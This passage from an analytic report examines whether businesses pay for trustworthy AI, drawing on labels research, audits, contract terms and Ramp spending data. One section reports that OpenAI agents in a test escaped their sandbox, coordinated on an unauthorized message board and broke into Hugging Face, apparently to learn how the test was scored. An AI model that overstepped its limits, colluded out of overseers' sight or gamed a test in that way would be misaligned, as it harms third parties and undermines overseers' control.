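This fits the idea that buyers worry about who can read their data. But Chinese firms had little choice. OpenAI withdrew from China in 2024, Anthropic never sold Claude there, and Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad. Share prices also rose when firms in strategic sectors announced that they were adopting AI, but fell or stayed flat when the AI was foreign. A manager might therefore have praised DeepSeek's data security because the law and investors favoured domestic AI.

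### Whether a label changes anyone's mind

Experiments can separate the effect of an assurance from everything else a buyer knows. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 others. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy but helped less with worries about a model's performance.

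*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), however, reviews a later experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues in which AI labels had no effect on trust. It explains the mixed results with the theory of a "trust tipping point", according to which labels increase trust most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and have little effect when they already trust it or strongly distrust it. If that is right, a certificate could greatly increase trust in an unknown startup but do very little for OpenAI. It might also do little for DeepSeek, at least with a buyer who has already ruled out Chinese suppliers.

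People also rate certificates as more important than experiments suggest they are. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers (software that manages investments) called professional designations very important in choosing a financial adviser. It also reviews experiments in which labels did not change trust.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. A control group saw no label, while the others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The notice had no measurable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and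 their trust in its performance by 0.11.

These effects are small. A gap of 0.18 standard deviations means that if we picked one person who had seen the warning and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would trust the AI more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The warnings had even less influence on whether people followed the AI's advice.

All of these participants were acting for themselves. A bank's purchasing team has lawyers, a checklist and someone accountable if things go wrong, so it could respond to a certificate much more strongly than a consumer does.

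### What a purchasing team checks

American companies often begin by asking a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm compares the supplier's controls with criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

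A bank can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the developer promptly removes former employees' access to its servers, but not whether the model invents facts or helps fraudsters. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It also decides which systems the report covers, so the bank should check that they include the service it plans to buy.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, deals with AI more directly. A certified company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess how its systems could affect others, and keep reviewing its procedures. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company can omit those it shows don't apply. The certificate lasts three years, and an auditor returns every year during that time.

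The certificate covers how a company manages AI, and the auditor doesn't test whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, seventeen months before it released Fable 5 with limits it hid from users. Its management system may have worked as described while senior people made a poor decision within it.

Both audits are harder to fake than a safety policy because an outside firm has to sign them. But most large suppliers can pass a SOC 2 audit, so requiring one mainly excludes small or disorganized suppliers.

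The contract covers some of what the audits leave out. Large developers generally promise not to train on business customers' data without the customer's consent, and many delete the data after about 30 days. Some customers can negotiate for the developer to keep nothing. A court can override these terms, as happened in May 2025, when an American judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many API customers.

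Liability clauses usually cap what the developer owes at about a year's fees and exclude lost business. The customer in the earlier example paid $50 a month, so it could recover at most $600 of its $1,000 loss and might get nothing.

Exit clauses set out how much notice each side must give and what happens to the customer's data. The AI Downside, an anonymous website that documents harm from AI, gives an example in *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). Cursor is a programming tool with about a million paying users. After SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, OpenAI told SpaceX on August 29 that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

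Cursor therefore had 75 days to adjust, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 had none in June. But Cursor's own customers had no say in the contract and may never have seen it. A company that gets its AI through another firm's product depends on the exit clause in its own contract with that firm and on the one in the firm's contract with the model developer, which it usually can't read.

In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, suggests that buyers ask where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the servers, how updates arrive and whether anyone independent can audit the model. A developer's policy on catastrophic risks would cover almost none of these questions.

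Many purchases skip the checklist. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users instead of central purchasing, compared with 7% for traditional software. The share may be close to 40% if it includes employees who pay for tools like ChatGPT with their own cards. They also found that 47% of the AI deals companies explored ended in real use, compared with 25% for other online software. They think the immediate benefits lead companies to cut their usual procedures short.

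### What companies pay for

Businesses have mostly bought closed models. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported mid-year that open-source models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. By November their share had fallen to 11%, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 88%.

That 88% figure is widely cited, including by Kostanyan, who uses it in a World Economic Forum article to argue that AI is dangerously concentrated. It comes from a survey by Tully and colleagues, who asked companies how much of their AI work ran on each model, gave larger users more weight and compared the results with public information about revenue. The survey covers American companies that buy models through an API. It excludes employees' ChatGPT subscriptions and everyone outside the United States, including most of the buyers that export policy is about.

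Figures for the use of Chinese models vary far more. Tully and colleagues put them at 1% of companies' API use. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives put them at 63% of American traffic on OpenRouter in the first week of July 2026, up from less than 10% a year before. In *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, Zhang (2026) reports for China's state-run Global Times that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Ramp, which provides business cards and bill payment, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that 6.4% of its AI-buying customers used platforms that offer such models.

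| Measure | Result | Where the data comes from | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of API use, November 2025 | 1% | Menlo's survey | American companies already using AI |
| Share of tokens, July 2026 | 63% | OpenRouter's traffic | American users of one marketplace |
| Downloads of Qwen, six months to August 2026 | 3 billion | Hugging Face's counts | Anyone downloading open models, including automated systems |
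| Firms using platforms that offer Chinese and other open models, August 2026 | 6.4% | Ramp's payment records | American firms that use Ramp and pay for AI |

The first two figures are compatible. OpenRouter's traffic excludes what companies buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose American businesses used 1,000 tokens, 30 of them through OpenRouter. If 63% of those 30 went to Chinese models, that would be 19 tokens, or about 2% of the total. The Chinese share of spending would be even smaller, because Chinese models' tokens are cheap. The two figures are also eight months apart, and Chinese models improved a great deal in between.

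Download counts are an even weaker measure of how many companies use a model. An automated system that downloads a model every morning would add about 180 downloads in six months without adding a user. Someone choosing between the more than 460 Qwen models Alibaba has released may also download several. Nobody can download a closed model, so these counts can't show whether open models are replacing closed ones.

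Price influences which models some businesses choose. Flo Crivello, the founder of the startup Lindy, told Bloomberg that his company had switched from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek in June and now spent 90% less on running AI. He said that losing access to Chinese models would hurt but wouldn't be "the end of the world", because he expected American companies to release equally good open models within three to six months.

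At larger companies, the effect of price is easier to see in their choice of closed models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, although Ramp considered it the best model on the market. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Some businesses told Ramp that they now steer staff towards cheaper models by default.

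Ramp concluded that companies had reached the limit of what they would pay for performance, but they may have had other reasons to hesitate. Fable 5 had only just returned after Washington switched it off in June 2026, and a careful engineer might not want to build on a model that could be cut off again. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, who also blamed data-retention rules imposed by regulators. Anthropic had told users that it must keep their data for 30 days. Low sales of Fable 5 could reflect price, concerns about confidentiality, fear of another cut-off or some combination of these.

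Most companies stay with the same model provider. According to BigDATAwire, Menlo found in mid-2025 that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. The a16z survey found that OpenAI customers were still using older models because those models worked well enough. But companies often add a supplier without dropping one, and 81% of the executives in that survey used or were testing at least three model families. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 96.4% of firms using platforms that offered open models in June 2026 also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

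SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, was the fastest-growing supplier in October despite its failing safety grade and very low transparency score. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3%, while Anthropic's share rose by half as much. Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's growth to its coding product, a popular agent and its huge supply of computing power. SpaceXAI started from a small base, and Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, still has about seven times as many customers on Ramp.

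### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which gave buyers an unusually public reason to trust OpenAI less. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days.

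OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had used an unauthorized message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

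OpenAI was slow to explain the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more detail and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

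If buyers punish bad governance, OpenAI should have lost business after July. Ramp's monthly figures are the best public evidence of whether it did. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, they come from the card and bill payments of more than 70,000 American businesses.

| Month in 2026 | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying Anthropic | AI-buying firms using platforms that offer open models |
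|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 5.8% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 6.1% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 6.4% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | not reported |

OpenAI's share rose slightly. Anthropic's rose faster, extending its lead by 1.3 points between June and October. But the lead had grown by 1.5 points in June alone, before anyone had heard of the attack, so its growth slowed afterwards. Use of platforms with open models rose by about 0.3 points a month after June, much the same as earlier in the year. There is no sign in these figures that companies rushed to Anthropic or to models they could run themselves.

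A fairly small loss of customers should have been visible in OpenAI's share. OpenAI had about 28,000 customers among Ramp's businesses. If 5% of them had stopped paying, its share would have fallen by 2 percentage points, unless new customers had replaced them.

Departures by large customers are harder to detect from customer counts. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. On Ramp that would be about 700 firms. If 50 of them had left OpenAI, its share of customers would have fallen by only 0.07 points, but its revenue from Ramp's businesses could have dropped by about 6%. The spending figures make such a loss unlikely. In August Kharazian said OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among American companies, and in October spending on OpenAI's tokens rose by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate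 AI market* (Kitson, 2026) notes that neither company published its accounts at the time, so outsiders had to rely on payment data like this.

OpenAI also led in a survey taken the month after its agents attacked another company. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 53 of 162 companies named OpenAI's platform as their main one for running AI agents, compared with 39 for Google's and 18 for Anthropic's.

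No large customer seems to have announced that it was leaving OpenAI because of the attack, though companies rarely explain such decisions in public. The best-known contract to end was Cursor's, and it was OpenAI that ended it.

OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack. It had a popular new model that summer, and both companies cut their prices in August. Many customers were probably partway through annual contracts, so some of the damage may only appear at renewal. The businesses Ramp tracks are also American and lean towards technology. In March, half of them paid for AI, while the US government's estimate for all businesses was 18.9%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). Businesses in other countries and industries, such as German hospitals, might have reacted quite differently.

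OpenAI's customers also had little reason to think they had been harmed. The agents attacked a third party, so a company that uses ChatGPT to draft contracts could regard the attack as someone else's problem. If the agents had leaked customers' files, customers might have spent much less. Customers who wanted to leave also had few alternatives with a clean record, because Anthropic began disclosing its own models' break-ins on July 30.

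Most of OpenAI's customers probably stayed because the product still worked. They didn't leave in July, when the company had explained very little. Its response may also have helped keep them, which would support the governance view. OpenAI paused some training in August, tightened its monitoring and let outsiders publish an embarrassing account of what had happened.

### A minimum condition or a reason to pay more

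If businesses paid a little more for each gain in trustworthiness, OpenAI should have lost customers or revenue after the attack. If they only require a minimum level of trust, as in the earlier example of the hospital's lawyers, a supplier can lose some trust without losing sales. Suppose a bank scores suppliers' trustworthiness from 0 to 10 and rejects any below 6. OpenAI could fall from 8 to 7 and keep the bank's business, but would lose all of it by falling to 5.

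The evidence better fits the view that these practices are a minimum condition. That would explain why customers reacted little to the attack, why labels do little for suppliers that people already trust, and why companies ask every supplier for the same security audit. It also means that the calm response of OpenAI's customers over the summer is a poor guide to what would happen after a second attack, particularly one that exposed their data.

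The minimum standard that buyers set for a model seems to depend on the work. Chinese firms used foreign models for translation and customer service but kept them away from sensitive data. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service chatbot, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that no user data goes to foreign entities. American and Chinese companies apparently both accept foreign models for routine customer questions, even though they distrust each other's governments.

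Much of the market sets a low minimum standard for developers or doesn't check whether they meet it. Employees who buy tools with their own cards haven't asked for a SOC 2 report. SpaceXAI's rapid growth suggests that many firms have no minimum for a developer's safety record, or set it so low that a developer with a failing grade can meet it.

The strongest argument for a trust premium is that so few large companies use Chinese models. Sai Molige of the security company Forescout told ITPro that these models cost 60% to 90% less to run. A company that spends $100,000 a year on a closed American model when a Chinese one would cost $10,000 to $40,000 may be paying partly for trust, which Ramp lists among the advantages that OpenAI and Anthropic still have. But it is also paying for better performance on some tasks, for technical support, and to avoid hiring people to run the model. The executives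 in the a16z survey said that the total costs of open and closed models were increasingly similar.

Comparing prices across companies that host the same open-weight model would make it easier to measure how much extra businesses pay for a provider they trust. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, and American companies run the same weights on their servers. If businesses regularly paid an American host twice DeepSeek's price for the same model at the same speed, they would be paying most of the difference to keep their data out of China. OpenRouter already records which host handles each request and what the customer pays.
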